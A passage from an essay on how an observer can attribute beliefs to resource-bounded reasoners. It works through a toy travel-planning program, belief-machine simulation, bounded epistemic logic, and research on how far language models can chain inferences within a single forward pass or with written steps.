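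The initial set consists of what Quine called observation sentences, which are simple sentences, such as "it's snowing", that any competent speaker who witnessed the same event would accept. Jago also counts some reports of what other people said. The observer attributes the observation sentences that the agent's experience has justified, then uses what Jago calls a fan model to decide what else the agent believes.

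A fan model is a branching tree of states, each labelled with a set of sentences. The first state contains the agent's minimal beliefs. Each branch from a state adds exactly one sentence, which the agent could infer from the sentences already there by one of its rules. To decide how far along the branches to go, the observer finds the smallest set of sentences that would explain the behaviour she has seen, together with suitable desires. She then finds the nearest state that contains all of them, and counts the steps to it from the first state. Jago calls this number δ, and his definition is:

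*the agent believes φ if and only if some state δ steps from the first state contains φ.*

For the travel program, we can put the five stored formulas in the first state. The tree then has only one branch, which adds p1, p2, p3 and p4 in that order. An observer who gets the answer that the bus reaches the station after nine has to attribute p2 to the program to explain it, so δ is at least 2. If she sets δ at 2, she correctly predicts "yes" for p1 and "I don't know" for p3 and p4. If she types p2 into the belief base, p2 moves to the first state, and the same δ correctly predicts "yes" for p3 and p4.

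The prediction depends on which questions she has asked. If she had asked only about the valley road, she would have set δ at 1 and wrongly predicted "I don't know" for p2. A good estimate of δ therefore requires questions near the limit of what the system can do.

Jago's definition also attributes beliefs that an agent can't have worked out together. When δ is 2, his rule-based agent from the discount example believes both that Jones gets a discount on the iBook and that he gets one on the sunglasses, because each conclusion appears in some state. But no state at that depth contains both conclusions, so an observer would be wrong to expect the agent to add up the two discounts after two steps.

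The observer must also choose the inference rules. If she counts every valid inference as a single step, the agent is nearly omniscient again, because every logical consequence of its first state is one step away. Jago suggests using the rules people typically use, or the system's own rules if we know them. People often find modus tollens (inferring "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q") harder than modus ponens. A fan model can represent this by including modus ponens and leaving out modus tollens. In one standard set of rules, proving the conditional that corresponds to modus tollens takes seven steps.

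The fan model has the same fault that Jago found in two methods for revising downwards, because δ applies equally to every subject. He proposes to correct this with a relevance network, which places less related sentences further apart. The observer then ignores any branch that goes too far from the sentences that explain the agent's behaviour. To explain why someone changed into flat shoes after checking the weather, for example, she can ignore branches that include the conclusion that murder is wrong. Jago doesn't explain how to measure these distances. Someone who revises downwards could also use the network to ignore irrelevant beliefs, so it isn't a reason to prefer building up.

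For some values of δ, the agent believes φ and φ→ψ but not ψ. Jago admits that this sounds odd, but compares it to drawing a line between red and orange in a series of colour patches. The states on either side of the line are very similar, and the observer draws the line where it helps her predict what the agent will do.

### How much rationality a prediction needs

Dennett could reply that Jago has taken the idealisation too literally. In the passage about revising downwards, Dennett adds that the observer only needs the system to be rational enough to reach the implications relevant to its current situation. An observer of Ana's travel program therefore doesn't have to predict that it will prove theorems.

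But the winning line is relevant to the chess player's situation, and Ana needs to know whether she will miss her train. An observer can use relevance to exclude conclusions that a system has no reason to look for, but not to identify which of the remaining conclusions are too hard for the system to reach.

The reply is stronger if "rational enough" means as rational as the system's behaviour shows it to be. Jago quotes Dennett's remark as the principle for choosing δ. On this reading, both philosophers attribute the same beliefs to the travel program once they have seen enough answers, and they disagree mainly about what to predict before then. Someone who starts by assuming perfect rationality expects "yes" until the program fails, while someone who starts with a limited reasoner and builds up expects "I don't know" until it succeeds. Assuming perfect rationality works better against a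 strong chess computer, which will usually find a good move that its opponent has overlooked, but building up works better against a novice.

In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak argues that an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires must make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate given what it wants. An observer could predict nothing by attributing beliefs to an agent that made none of these inferences, while requiring all of them would mean that no human being has beliefs. The travel program can meet Cherniak's condition, since it infers p1 and p2 but not p3 or p4.

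The word "some" is too vague for an observer to predict particular answers. A program that inferred p3 and p4 when asked, but never p1 or p2, would also make some of the inferences. Cherniak therefore thinks that an observer also needs a theory of which inferences are easier for the agent. For the travel program, the observer can just count the steps. For a language model, the observer would have to discover what makes an inference easy, which may differ from what makes it easy for people.

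### Suitable internal states

Representationalists think that behaviour is not enough for belief. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains, they hold that a believer must have some internal structure that reflects what it believes, perhaps a sentence in an internal language of thought. An interpretationist can accept such a structure as evidence but doesn't require it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply this form of interpretationism to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, so on their account a model's beliefs need not correspond to any particular internal structure.

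In Beckmann and Butlin's example, a user mentions a personal detail to a language model, which refers to it later in the conversation. An interpretationist may say that the model, or something in it, formed and used a belief. A representationalist may agree, but would also look for a representation of the detail that helped produce the later reply. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of finding such representations are too fragile, and that research on language models should start from behaviour.

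Jago sides with Dennett. He asks what a mental representation of there being no pink elephants dancing on campus would consist of. A representation of part of the campus wouldn't do, because there could be elephants elsewhere. A representation isn't sufficient for belief either. Someone with poor eyesight who often mistakes coils of rope for snakes may seem to see a snake in the garden without believing that one is there.

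Limits on reasoning matter in practice to this dispute. A language agent is a program that combines a language model with a written memory. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the best candidate for such an agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory whose content is P. Suppose an agent's memory contains p2 and p2→p3, but not p3, the claim that Ana misses her train. If a belief has to be a stored sentence, the agent doesn't yet believe p3. On Jago's account it does, provided it could reach p3 within its limits. The two accounts differ over consequences that the agent could draw but hasn't, and on both accounts it doesn't believe consequences that it can't reach.

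### Whether language models have beliefs at all

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) warns that words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are, and he recommends keeping in mind how the models work. Someone might argue, for example, that a language model only computes which words are likely to come next, which is different from taking anything to be true.

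In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject arguments that start from such low-level computational details. They argue that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense, but leave consciousness aside.

Even philosophers who use the intentional stance disagree about what its success proves. Dennett wrote that a system whose behaviour we can predict well using the stance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system really is, and calls for independent evidence before anyone claims that language models have real beliefs.

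David Chalmers takes a middle position in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, where he describes language models as having "quasi-beliefs". He defines a quasi-belief exactly as interpretationists define a belief, but offers this only as a definition of a new term, not as a theory of belief (quoted in Congdon 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*).

We can't use evidence about limited reasoning to decide between Dennett and Chalmers, because they attribute the same sentences to the same systems and differ only in what they call the result. If we describe the travel program as having quasi-beliefs, we still need to know whether it quasi-believes that Ana misses her train. Jago's two bounds apply in the same way whether we call these states beliefs or quasi-beliefs.

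Limited reasoning matters more when someone cites a model's reasoning errors as evidence that it has no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply that such errors often resemble human ones and don't show that a system isn't an agent. The chess player's case supports their reply, since nobody would conclude from his defeat that he has no beliefs about chess. But an interpretationist can't ignore errors altogether, because on that view a system has beliefs only if some set of beliefs predicts its answers well. Whether a set of beliefs does so may depend on how much reasoning the observer expects. An observer who expects a language model to draw every consequence of what it says may find its answers too inconsistent to interpret. The same answers may fit a simple set of beliefs if the observer expects only short inferences.

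## Can an observer work out beliefs from answers without knowing how the system reasons?

An observer who corrects for a system's limits still has to decide which inferences are easy for it. As a shortcut, she can use her own reasoning as the model. If she knows that Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, she can ask what she would believe in Mary's place and conclude that Mary expects rain. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), who give this example in *A computational model of belief*, call this simulative reasoning. Jago's chess examples suggested that it works only between reasoners of similar ability. Kaplan and Schubert specify exactly what must be similar, and what other conditions must hold, for a simulation to yield only correct attributions.

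### The belief machine

Like Soysal, Kaplan and Schubert take people to believe whatever they can see to be true without conscious effort, given what they have learned. A belief machine is a model of this effortless reasoning. It has four components:

- a set of possible states;
- an initial state S₀, before the machine has learned anything;
- a function TELL(S, φ), which gives the state that the machine enters if it is in state S and someone tells it the sentence φ;
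- a function ASK(S, φ), which returns "yes" if a machine in state S believes φ and "no" otherwise.

The machine has to answer every question in finite time, but it can store its information in any form, such as a map or a diagram. It can also reject what someone tells it. A "no" means only that the machine doesn't believe φ, so it may believe φ is false or have no view.

The travel program fits this description. Its initial state is an empty belief base, TELL adds a formula, and ASK returns "yes" if the program can derive the queried formula in at most two rule applications. After TELL has added the five stored formulas, ASK returns "yes" for p2 and "no" for p3.

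Now suppose an observer knows some of the things that an agent a believes. She takes a fresh copy of a's machine, tells it those sentences one after another, and asks it about ψ. The simulation rule is:

*if a believes φ₁, ..., φₙ, and ASK(TELL(S₀, φ₁, ..., φₙ), ψ) = yes, then a believes ψ.*

The rule lets the observer ignore the many other things the agent has probably learned. If the copy answers "no", she can't tell whether the agent believes ψ, because the agent may have inferred it from something she doesn't know about. But if the copy no longer believes one of the φs after hearing all of them, a second rule lets her conclude that no agent with this machine believes all the φs at once.

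### When the simulation rule is sound

Kaplan and Schubert prove that the simulation rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion if the machine meets three conditions. The conditions use the idea of accepting a sentence without loss, which means coming to believe the sentence on hearing it while keeping all earlier beliefs.

- **Closure:** telling the machine something it already believes doesn't change what it believes.
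- **Finite basis:** for every state, there is a finite list of sentences that a machine starting from S₀ would accept without loss, one after another, and that would leave it with the same beliefs as in that state.
- **Commutativity:** if a machine accepts a list of sentences without loss in one order, it accepts them without loss in any order and ends up with the same beliefs.

The proof compares the copy with the agent. By the finite basis condition, a fresh machine told some list of sentences χ₁, ..., χₘ would have exactly the agent's beliefs. The agent believes all the φs, so this machine does too. By closure, telling it the φs after the χs changes nothing. By commutativity, telling a fresh machine the φs before the χs leads to the same beliefs.

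In that second order, once the machine has received the φs, it is in the same position as the observer's copy, so it believes ψ. It then receives the χs and accepts them without loss, so it still believes ψ. Its beliefs are now the same as the agent's, so the agent also believes ψ.

A machine can revise its beliefs and still meet all three conditions, as one of Kaplan and Schubert's examples does. This machine stores statements in the order in which it learned them. When someone tells it something that contradicts its beliefs, it discards stored statements until it no longer believes the opposite, using the order of learning to decide which to discard.

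### Failures with an exact copy

The travel program meets the finite basis and commutativity conditions but violates closure. If someone tells it p2, which it already affirms, it starts to affirm p3 and p4.

This makes simulation unreliable even with a perfect copy. Suppose the observer has seen the program answer "yes" to p2 and to the rule p2→p3. She gives the copy both and asks whether Ana misses her train (p3). The copy is one step away from p3 and answers "yes", so she attributes this belief to the original. But the original answers "I don't know", because it first had to derive p2, which the copy received as a premise. The copy would have given the same answers as the original if she had given it the five stored formulas, but she can't tell from the answers which formulas those are.

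Kaplan and Schubert allow an agent to have other ways of reasoning outside its belief machine. A mathematician may discover by reflection that her beliefs have a surprising consequence, and her beliefs then change without violating closure. This works if easy inferences differ in kind from hard ones, but the travel program makes only one kind of inference, and a counter stops it after two inferences.

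Konolige suggested describing such programs by attaching to each sentence the number of steps it took to derive. If φ has the number k and φ→ψ has the number l, the system may add ψ with the number k + l + 1, if that is within its limit. For the travel program, p2 has the number 2 and p2→p3 has the number 0, so p3 would get the number 3, which is over the limit. A copy that received p2 along with its number would correctly stop before deriving p3.

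Kaplan and Schubert reject this proposal because it puts the numbers into the sentences that the agent believes. The language would then contain sentences consisting only of a number, and it is unclear what someone would be attributing to the agent with such a sentence. This objection doesn't apply to an observer who keeps the numbers in her own notes, but the program doesn't give her a number with its "yes". If the system spends the same time on each step, she might estimate the number by timing the answer.

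Simulation can also mislead her when a system draws conclusions that it might later withdraw. Suppose a timetable assistant assumes that a scheduled bus will run unless someone reports a cancellation. The observer knows that it believes the 8:10 bus is on the schedule, so her copy concludes that the bus will run, but someone has told the original that the bus is cancelled. The assistant violates commutativity. If it is told about the cancellation before the schedule, it accepts both without giving up any belief, but if it is told about the schedule first, it concludes that the bus will run and then has to withdraw that conclusion. Kaplan and Schubert point out that no machine that reasons this way can meet both the finite basis and commutativity conditions.

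A similar problem arises with a machine that affirms "I do not believe φ" whenever it doesn't believe φ. A copy that has been told only about the snow will affirm that it doesn't believe the museum opens on Mondays, though the original may have learned that it does. The finite basis condition fails here because the machine starts with this belief about itself, and no list of sentences that it accepts without losing any beliefs could remove it.

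Kaplan and Schubert also describe a rule by Haas that doesn't need closure. It lets the observer attribute ψ only if she knows that the agent has begun trying to decide whether ψ is true. The rule is useful for agents that know how to answer a question but haven't thought about it yet. It doesn't make simulation work for the travel program, which has already tried to decide whether Ana misses her train and run out of steps.

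### Copies that are only similar

In all these cases, the observer had a machine just like the agent's. Kaplan and Schubert assume throughout that all agents have functionally identical belief machines, so any difference in their beliefs comes from what they have learned. They say this would be accurate for artificial agents built in the same way, and they consider it a reasonable first approximation for people. The assumption still allows two identical machines to reason differently, because a machine may learn new methods of inference from what people tell it.

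The assumption is much less plausible when a person simulates a machine. She would attribute too many beliefs to the travel program, and too few to a program that instantly multiplies twelve-digit numbers, because she would need paper to do the same multiplication. Two instances of the same language model are closer to identical, but they would still have to meet the other conditions.

Kaplan and Schubert suggest treating simulation as a rule of thumb when the two machines are only similar. They credit the technique to Hans Chalupsky and Stuart Shapiro, who worked on Cassie, an artificial agent they hoped would one day talk with people. Chalupsky and Shapiro's *Reasoning about Incomplete Agents* (1996) starts from the fact that real agents don't believe all the consequences of their basic beliefs. Cassie may therefore be wrong about what these agents believe, and she has to be able to revise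 her beliefs about them.

The observer also needs premises for the simulation, and she may use her own beliefs. According to *An ascription-based approach to speech acts*, a program called ViewGen does this by default, attributing each of its own beliefs to any other agent as needed unless it has evidence to the contrary. For example, it assumes that others share its belief that the world is round until it has evidence that someone believes the world is flat. It makes no such assumption about goals and intentions. Assuming shared beliefs is sensible for common knowledge, but it would lead an observer who happened to know the museum's opening hours to wrongly attribute that knowledge to the travel program.

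### Limited memory and the order of inference

A simulation also has to draw its conclusions in the right order if the system has limited memory. Alechina, Logan and colleagues (2009), in *Reasoning about Other Agents' Beliefs under Bounded Resources*, study observers whose own reasoning is limited. Each agent in their model has a store of premises and a working memory that can hold only a fixed number of formulas. The agent has to read a premise into working memory before using it, and a new formula may overwrite one already there. In each time step, the agent can take one action, such as reading a premise, drawing an inference or copying a formula from another agent, or it can do nothing.

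The agents reason by resolution, which combines two clauses when one contains a statement and the other contains its negation. For example, it produces "p1" from "p0" and "not p0, or p1". The agents also use this rule to predict one another's beliefs. If agent A believes that agent B believes two clauses that resolution can combine, A may conclude that B will believe the result at the next time step. This inference takes one of A's own steps. Alechina and colleagues say that their argument doesn't depend on resolution and that they could have used modus ponens instead.

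A's conclusion is reasonable, but B may use that step differently. Suppose B's working memory has room for three formulas and contains p0, p0→p1 and p0→c, where c is the statement that the driver fits snow chains. B applies modus ponens to p0 and one of the rules, then writes its conclusion over the other rule, which it never reads again.

| | B uses p0→p1 first | B uses p0→c first |
|---|---|---|
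| Memory at the start | p0, p0→p1, p0→c | p0, p0→p1, p0→c |
| Memory after one step | p0, p0→p1, p1 | p0, p0→c, c |
| Does B ever believe p1? | Yes | No |
| Does B ever believe c? | No | Yes |

An observer who knows B's starting memory and its only rule of inference may still attribute p1 to B, even though B will never believe it. Waiting doesn't help her, because B has lost the rule it would need to conclude p1. If B did read that rule again, it might keep switching between the two conclusions, and she would have to know when it switches to attribute either one correctly. In Jago's logic for rule-based agents, by contrast, an agent never forgets, so it can always return to a conclusion it passed over and draw it later.

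Mistakes like this are why Alechina and Logan find that limited agents have no guarantee of ascribing beliefs to one another correctly, even in the limit. They also prove that if a resource-bounded agent knows another agent's reasoning strategy, which they represent as a preference among formulas, its ascriptions to that agent are correct in the limit. In the example, the observer would need to know only which rule B prefers. Even then, the observer can still make mistakes along the way.

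Knowing the strategy also reduces the number of possibilities an observer has to consider. An agent with four independent rules ready to apply can use them in 24 different orders, and after two steps it may have any of six different sets of new beliefs. A known strategy leaves one order and one set. *Verifying Requirements for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Rakib, 2011) reports experiments and a complexity analysis suggesting that a standard program for checking the behaviour of such systems would be unlikely to handle problems of reasonable size unless it had fewer possibilities to check. One of its two remedies is to give the program the agents' reasoning strategy. The other is to replace some agents with a description of their external behaviour over time, which avoids modelling their reasoning but requires a correct description.

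### Two systems that give the same answers

An observer who has only the answers must try to infer the strategy, rules and budget from them. The following two systems show why this is difficult.

System A is the travel program, with its five stored formulas and its limit of two rule applications. System B has no limit, but its belief base contains only p0, p0→p1, p1→p2 and p3→p4. Both systems affirm p0, p1 and p2, and both answer "I don't know" about p3 and p4. System A stops at p2 because it has reached its limit, and System B stops there because it lacks the rule p2→p3.

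System A has all the information it needs to conclude that Ana misses her train, and it is committed to that conclusion. System B has no information about what happens if the bus is late. If Ana complained afterwards that the system had known enough to warn her, she would be right only if she had used System A.

The observer can distinguish the two systems by telling each one p2 and then asking about p4. System A now needs only two steps, from p2 to p3 and from p3 to p4, so it answers "yes". System B still can't get from p2 to p3, so it answers "I don't know" however long it runs.

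She could also have asked directly about the rule. System A affirms p2→p3 because it has stored it, and System B does not. But asking about a rule won't always distinguish two systems. System C makes no inferences and only affirms the seven sentences on a list: System A's five stored formulas, plus p1 and p2. If nobody tells them anything new, A and C give the same answer to every possible question.

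| | Asked about p0 to p4 | Asked about p2→p3 | Told p2, then asked about p4 | Told p3, then asked about p4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | "Yes" up to p2 | "Yes" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| System B | "Yes" up to p2 | "I don't know" | "I don't know" | "Yes" |
| System C | "Yes" up to p2 | "Yes" | "I don't know" | "I don't know" |

In terms of belief machines, an observer who only asks questions can learn at most what ASK returns in the system's current state. She can't learn TELL, which determines how the system's answers will change when it learns something. Two systems can give the same answer to every question now and different answers once they are told the same piece of news. An observer who only reads transcripts can't choose what the system is told, so she can see how its answers change only if a user happened to mention something relevant, such as that the bus was late.

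Telling a system something as a test can change its beliefs. After the test, System A believes p2 independently of the snow, so it will answer later questions about Ana's train differently. The observer should therefore use a copy or reset the system afterwards. The test also assumes that the system accepts what the observer tells it. A system that rejected p2 as unreliable would answer "I don't know" about p4 for a reason unrelated to its rules or budget.

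No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. Someone could extend System C's list to include the right answers after each piece of news, and the system would then pass the tests it had failed. But the list would grow quickly, because ten possible pieces of news give 1,024 combinations and each would need its own set of answers. After enough varied tests, the observer can reasonably conclude that the system is making inferences.

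### Estimating the budget

An observer who knows roughly how a system reasons can estimate its budget from its answers. Suppose she knows the travel program's rules and thinks its limit is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 rule applications. Each answer now has a 10% chance of being the opposite of what the program's limit implies. The program answers "yes" to p2 and "I don't know" to p3.

If the limit is 2, the probability of getting both answers is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Under any other limit, one of the answers must be a mistake, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the limit is 2 rises from 20% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 4 × 0.09), or about 69%. The probability of each other limit falls to about 8%.

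Jacob, Gupta and Andreas develop this idea in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*. They treat the amount of computation an agent performs as a hidden variable and infer it from the agent's actions and goals. They apply the method to routes through a maze, what speakers say in a communication game, and moves in human chess games, where the inferred amount of computation correlates with the players' skill. An observer could make the same kind of estimate for Jago's chess player, whose defeat is evidence about how far ahead he could look.

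The method needs an assumption about which algorithm the budget limits. In the calculation above, the observer assumed that the program had all four rules. Suppose she now adds System B as a possibility and considers all six equally likely before she asks anything. System B and a limit of 2 both predict "yes" to p2 and "I don't know" to p3, so after those answers each has a probability of about 41%. Repeating the two questions a hundred times would leave them equally likely, since they predict the same answers.

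One better question can change the probabilities a lot. If she tells the program p2, asks about p4 and gets a "yes", the probability of a limit of 2 rises to about 74% and the probability of System B falls to about 8%. An observer who can ask only a few questions should therefore choose ones for which her remaining hypotheses predict different answers.

### Predicting answers in new situations

Sometimes the observer can't run the test she needs and has to predict how a system will behave in a situation she has never seen it in. Suppose a road sensor will start telling the program when the bus is late. The program will then be able to warn Ana about her interview only if it is System A. Its recorded answers to p0 to p4 fit both systems, so the observer can't predict whether it will be able to warn Ana unless she has some reason to think one system more likely. She can still predict that it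 will say "yes" when asked about the valley road, because both systems give that answer.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study the general problem in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They assume that an internal model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on what an observer can predict about its behaviour in new environments from its past behaviour alone. When many models fit the agent's past behaviour, the observer can often predict only a range of possible next actions. An unknown computational budget makes prediction harder, because the observer must consider combinations of models and budgets. For example, the travel program's answers fit a complete set of rules with a small budget as well as they fit an incomplete set with an unlimited one.

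### Observers with limits of their own

An observer may also be unable to think about what others think. To predict how Ben will react to the program's answer, the observer has to consider what Ben believes the program knows, and each further layer makes the reasoning harder. *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) gives each agent a limit on the number of layers it can handle.

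They measure a statement's modal depth by the number of "knows" operators nested inside one another. "There is snow on the pass" has depth 0, "the program knows there is snow on the pass" has depth 1, and "Ben knows that the program knows there is snow on the pass" has depth 2. Each agent also has a depth, which may differ from one state to another, and the condition for knowledge is:

*a knows φ in state s if and only if a's depth in s is at least the modal depth of φ, and φ is true in every state that a cannot distinguish from s.*

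An agent of depth 0 can know that there is snow, but it can't know anything about what others know. An observer needs a depth of at least 1 to know that the program knows something.

Within its depth, an agent is still logically omniscient, so an agent of depth 0 that knew the five stored formulas would know that Ana misses her interview. The logic and the travel program's step counter capture different limits.

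Arthaud and Rinard also allow agents to be unsure of their own depth and that of others. This matters when someone makes a public announcement. Taking in an announcement uses up an amount of an agent's depth equal to the announcement's modal depth. If Ana has depth 2 and someone announces that Ben knows about the snow, she has depth 1 left. An agent too shallow for the announcement can't tell whether anyone has made it. It also can no longer be certain what deeper agents don't know, because they may have just learned something it missed.

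Arthaud and Rinard apply the logic to the muddy children puzzle. Some children in a group have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if their own forehead is muddy.

Suppose only Ana and Ben are muddy. Ana sees that Ben is muddy and reasons that if she were clean, he would see no mud on anyone else and would know at once that he was muddy. When Ben doesn't answer the first time, she concludes that she is muddy too. With three muddy children, each has to reason about what a second child would conclude from a third child's silence, which takes another round.

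For k muddy children, Arthaud and Rinard prove that a child can solve the puzzle only if it has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that it does. They also give a sufficient condition, in which the child also knows that another child has a depth of at least k − 2, that this other child knows of another that is deep enough in turn, and so on.

The child needs this knowledge because another child's silence could mean either that he lacks information or that he can't do the reasoning. With three muddy children, Ana has to work out what Ben would have concluded from Cara's silence if Ana had been clean. If Ben can't reason about what Cara knows, he will stay silent whether Ana is muddy or clean, and Ana learns nothing from him. She can treat his silence as evidence that she is muddy only if she knows that he would have spoken up had she been clean. Similarly, an observer can treat the travel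 program's "I don't know" as evidence of missing information only if she knows that the program had enough steps.

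## How far do language models derive the consequences of what they have learned?

The observer could interpret the travel program's "I don't know" once she knew that the program stops after two rule applications. A language model's fixed sequence of layers also limits how much it can work out before it writes the next token, though no designer chooses a number of rule applications for it.

### What fits into one forward pass

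Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a forward pass into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step, so adding four numbers takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the count is at most 11,662 with the longest text the model accepts, and doubling the length of a text adds only 20 steps.

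Each token a model writes adds another pass, so a thousand tokens of working allow up to about a thousand times as many sequential operations. The limits differ for other architectures, such as DiffusionGemma, which refines its text over repeated passes instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that it may do up to 28.6 times as much hidden sequential work as the corresponding ordinary model, or only 1.1 times as much if people can read its intermediate results.

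These counts measure additions rather than inferences, so an observer can't use them to work out how many rules a model can apply in a row. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) calculates bounds on that number for an idealised transformer, the architecture behind most language models. With L layers, the longest chain of steps it can follow in one pass is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. That is 3 or 4 steps for three layers, and between 511 and 9,841 for ten.

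The number grows so quickly because a transformer can combine several pairs of rules in parallel. Given the travel program's rules, it could combine p0→p1 with p1→p2 to get p0→p2 while combining p2→p3 with p3→p4 to get p2→p4. In a second round, it could combine those two results to get p0→p4. The travel program applies rules one at a time, so it needs four steps to get from p0 to p4.

### Why written steps help

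*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys what transformers with a fixed number of layers can compute when the precision of their numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Essentially all known results place such models, when they don't use a chain of thought, inside TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. If the chain of thought can grow as a polynomial in the input's length, the models can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. This result assumes a simplified form of attention, in which the model averages over the highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest.

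If we draw each statement as a dot and each rule as an arrow, whether Ana misses her interview depends on whether the arrows lead from p0 to p4. The problem of telling whether arrows connect two dots is probably not in TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes this as evidence that transformers of fixed depth can't answer such questions directly. With a chain of thought, a model can write down each dot as it reaches it and continue from there. A few written steps aren't enough for long chains, however. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the input's length adds little power, and many sequential problems may need a number that grows linearly.

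Like the complexity results on human knowledge, these theorems describe what happens as questions grow without bound. Ana's chain has only four rules, so a model with a few dozen layers has enough layers to work through it. The theorems also describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may never find that setting.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) compares the theory with results on standard benchmarks by capping models' answers at a few dozen tokens and then letting the same models write out their steps. Under a 32-token cap, the models still scored 68–95% on multiple-choice knowledge tests, which the paper classes as shallow. Writing out steps tended to help more on benchmarks that the paper had assigned more sequential depth, with a rank correlation of 0.66. The comparison is only approximate, because a 32-token cap still allows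 32 passes.

### Joining two facts without writing

A person who knows that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that its capital is Copenhagen can answer the question "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?" Researchers call this a two-hop question and Denmark the bridge. A model has a compositionality gap if it answers both single-hop questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) traces the term to 2022 experiments on GPT-3 and finds the gap again in newer models.

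The gap remains in 2026. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off. The questions chained facts from Wikidata, a public database, and the models knew every fact.

| Where the facts were | Hops | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's memory only | 2 | 37–64% |
| In the model's memory only | 4 or more | 12% at most |
| In the prompt, under invented names | up to 3 | 94% or more |
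| In the prompt, under their real names | 6 | 36–71% |

When the prompt contains the facts, these models can evidently follow a chain of three steps without writing the steps out. They have much more trouble when they must also retrieve each fact from their weights.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models, with one to two billion parameters, on 20 two-hop chains. Each model answered at least 19 of the 20 questions correctly for each hop separately, but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions. The models typically failed by retrieving the first fact and stopping there, so they gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country.

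Having the facts in the prompt doesn't always help. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) trained models with up to eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens and tested them before any fine-tuning. Three sentences in the prompt gave people's birth years, and three more said that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of those other people, and guessing would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers were right about 50% of the time, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of background text. These models had 32 layers, far more than a two-step problem should require, so they were probably limited by what they had learned rather than by their depth.

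Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some of the facts also appeared inside two-hop examples. It learned to answer new two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared in those examples, but stayed near chance on the rest however long they trained it.

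Zhang and colleagues found that the model had usually identified the bridge by its fifth layer. The later layers then had to look up a fact about the bridge, but for many facts they had never learned to do this. When someone asks about a single fact, the early layers find the answer and the later ones only have to pass it on. Running the same layers twice largely removed the problem, because the second run could look up facts as the first did.

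The results in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) support the same conclusion. The models it describes could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but they rarely answered a question that combined the two facts if training had never included those people in such a question.

This makes a language model harder to predict than the travel program. The model can complete one derivation but fail at another of the same length, even when it holds the premises of both equally firmly, because of how training used one of the premises. An observer who estimated a step limit from some of the model's answers, as Jago suggests, would then mispredict others.

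### Misleading successes and failures

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) shows how easily an observer could draw the wrong conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They also trained the models on 450 worked examples of questions that combined two such facts about other couples. The models learned the new facts and could usually work out where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

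The same models succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or appeared together in the prompt, so an observer would be wrong to conclude that they couldn't combine facts silently at all. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language.

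A model can also give a correct answer without deriving it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it has often seen that name near hers. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer may have appeared together in training.

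One correct answer to each single-hop question doesn't show that the model reliably holds both premises. *Composition Collapse* (2026) recommends first checking that the model gives the same answer when each question is paraphrased. An observer can attribute a wrong combined answer to a failure to combine the facts only if the model passes this check.

### Facts asked backwards

Language models that have learned that Alice's husband is Bob often can't produce the consequence that Bob's wife is Alice. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the "reversal curse" in a 2024 paper. The travel program misses some consequences for a similar reason. It lacks the kind of inference needed to derive them, so more steps wouldn't help.

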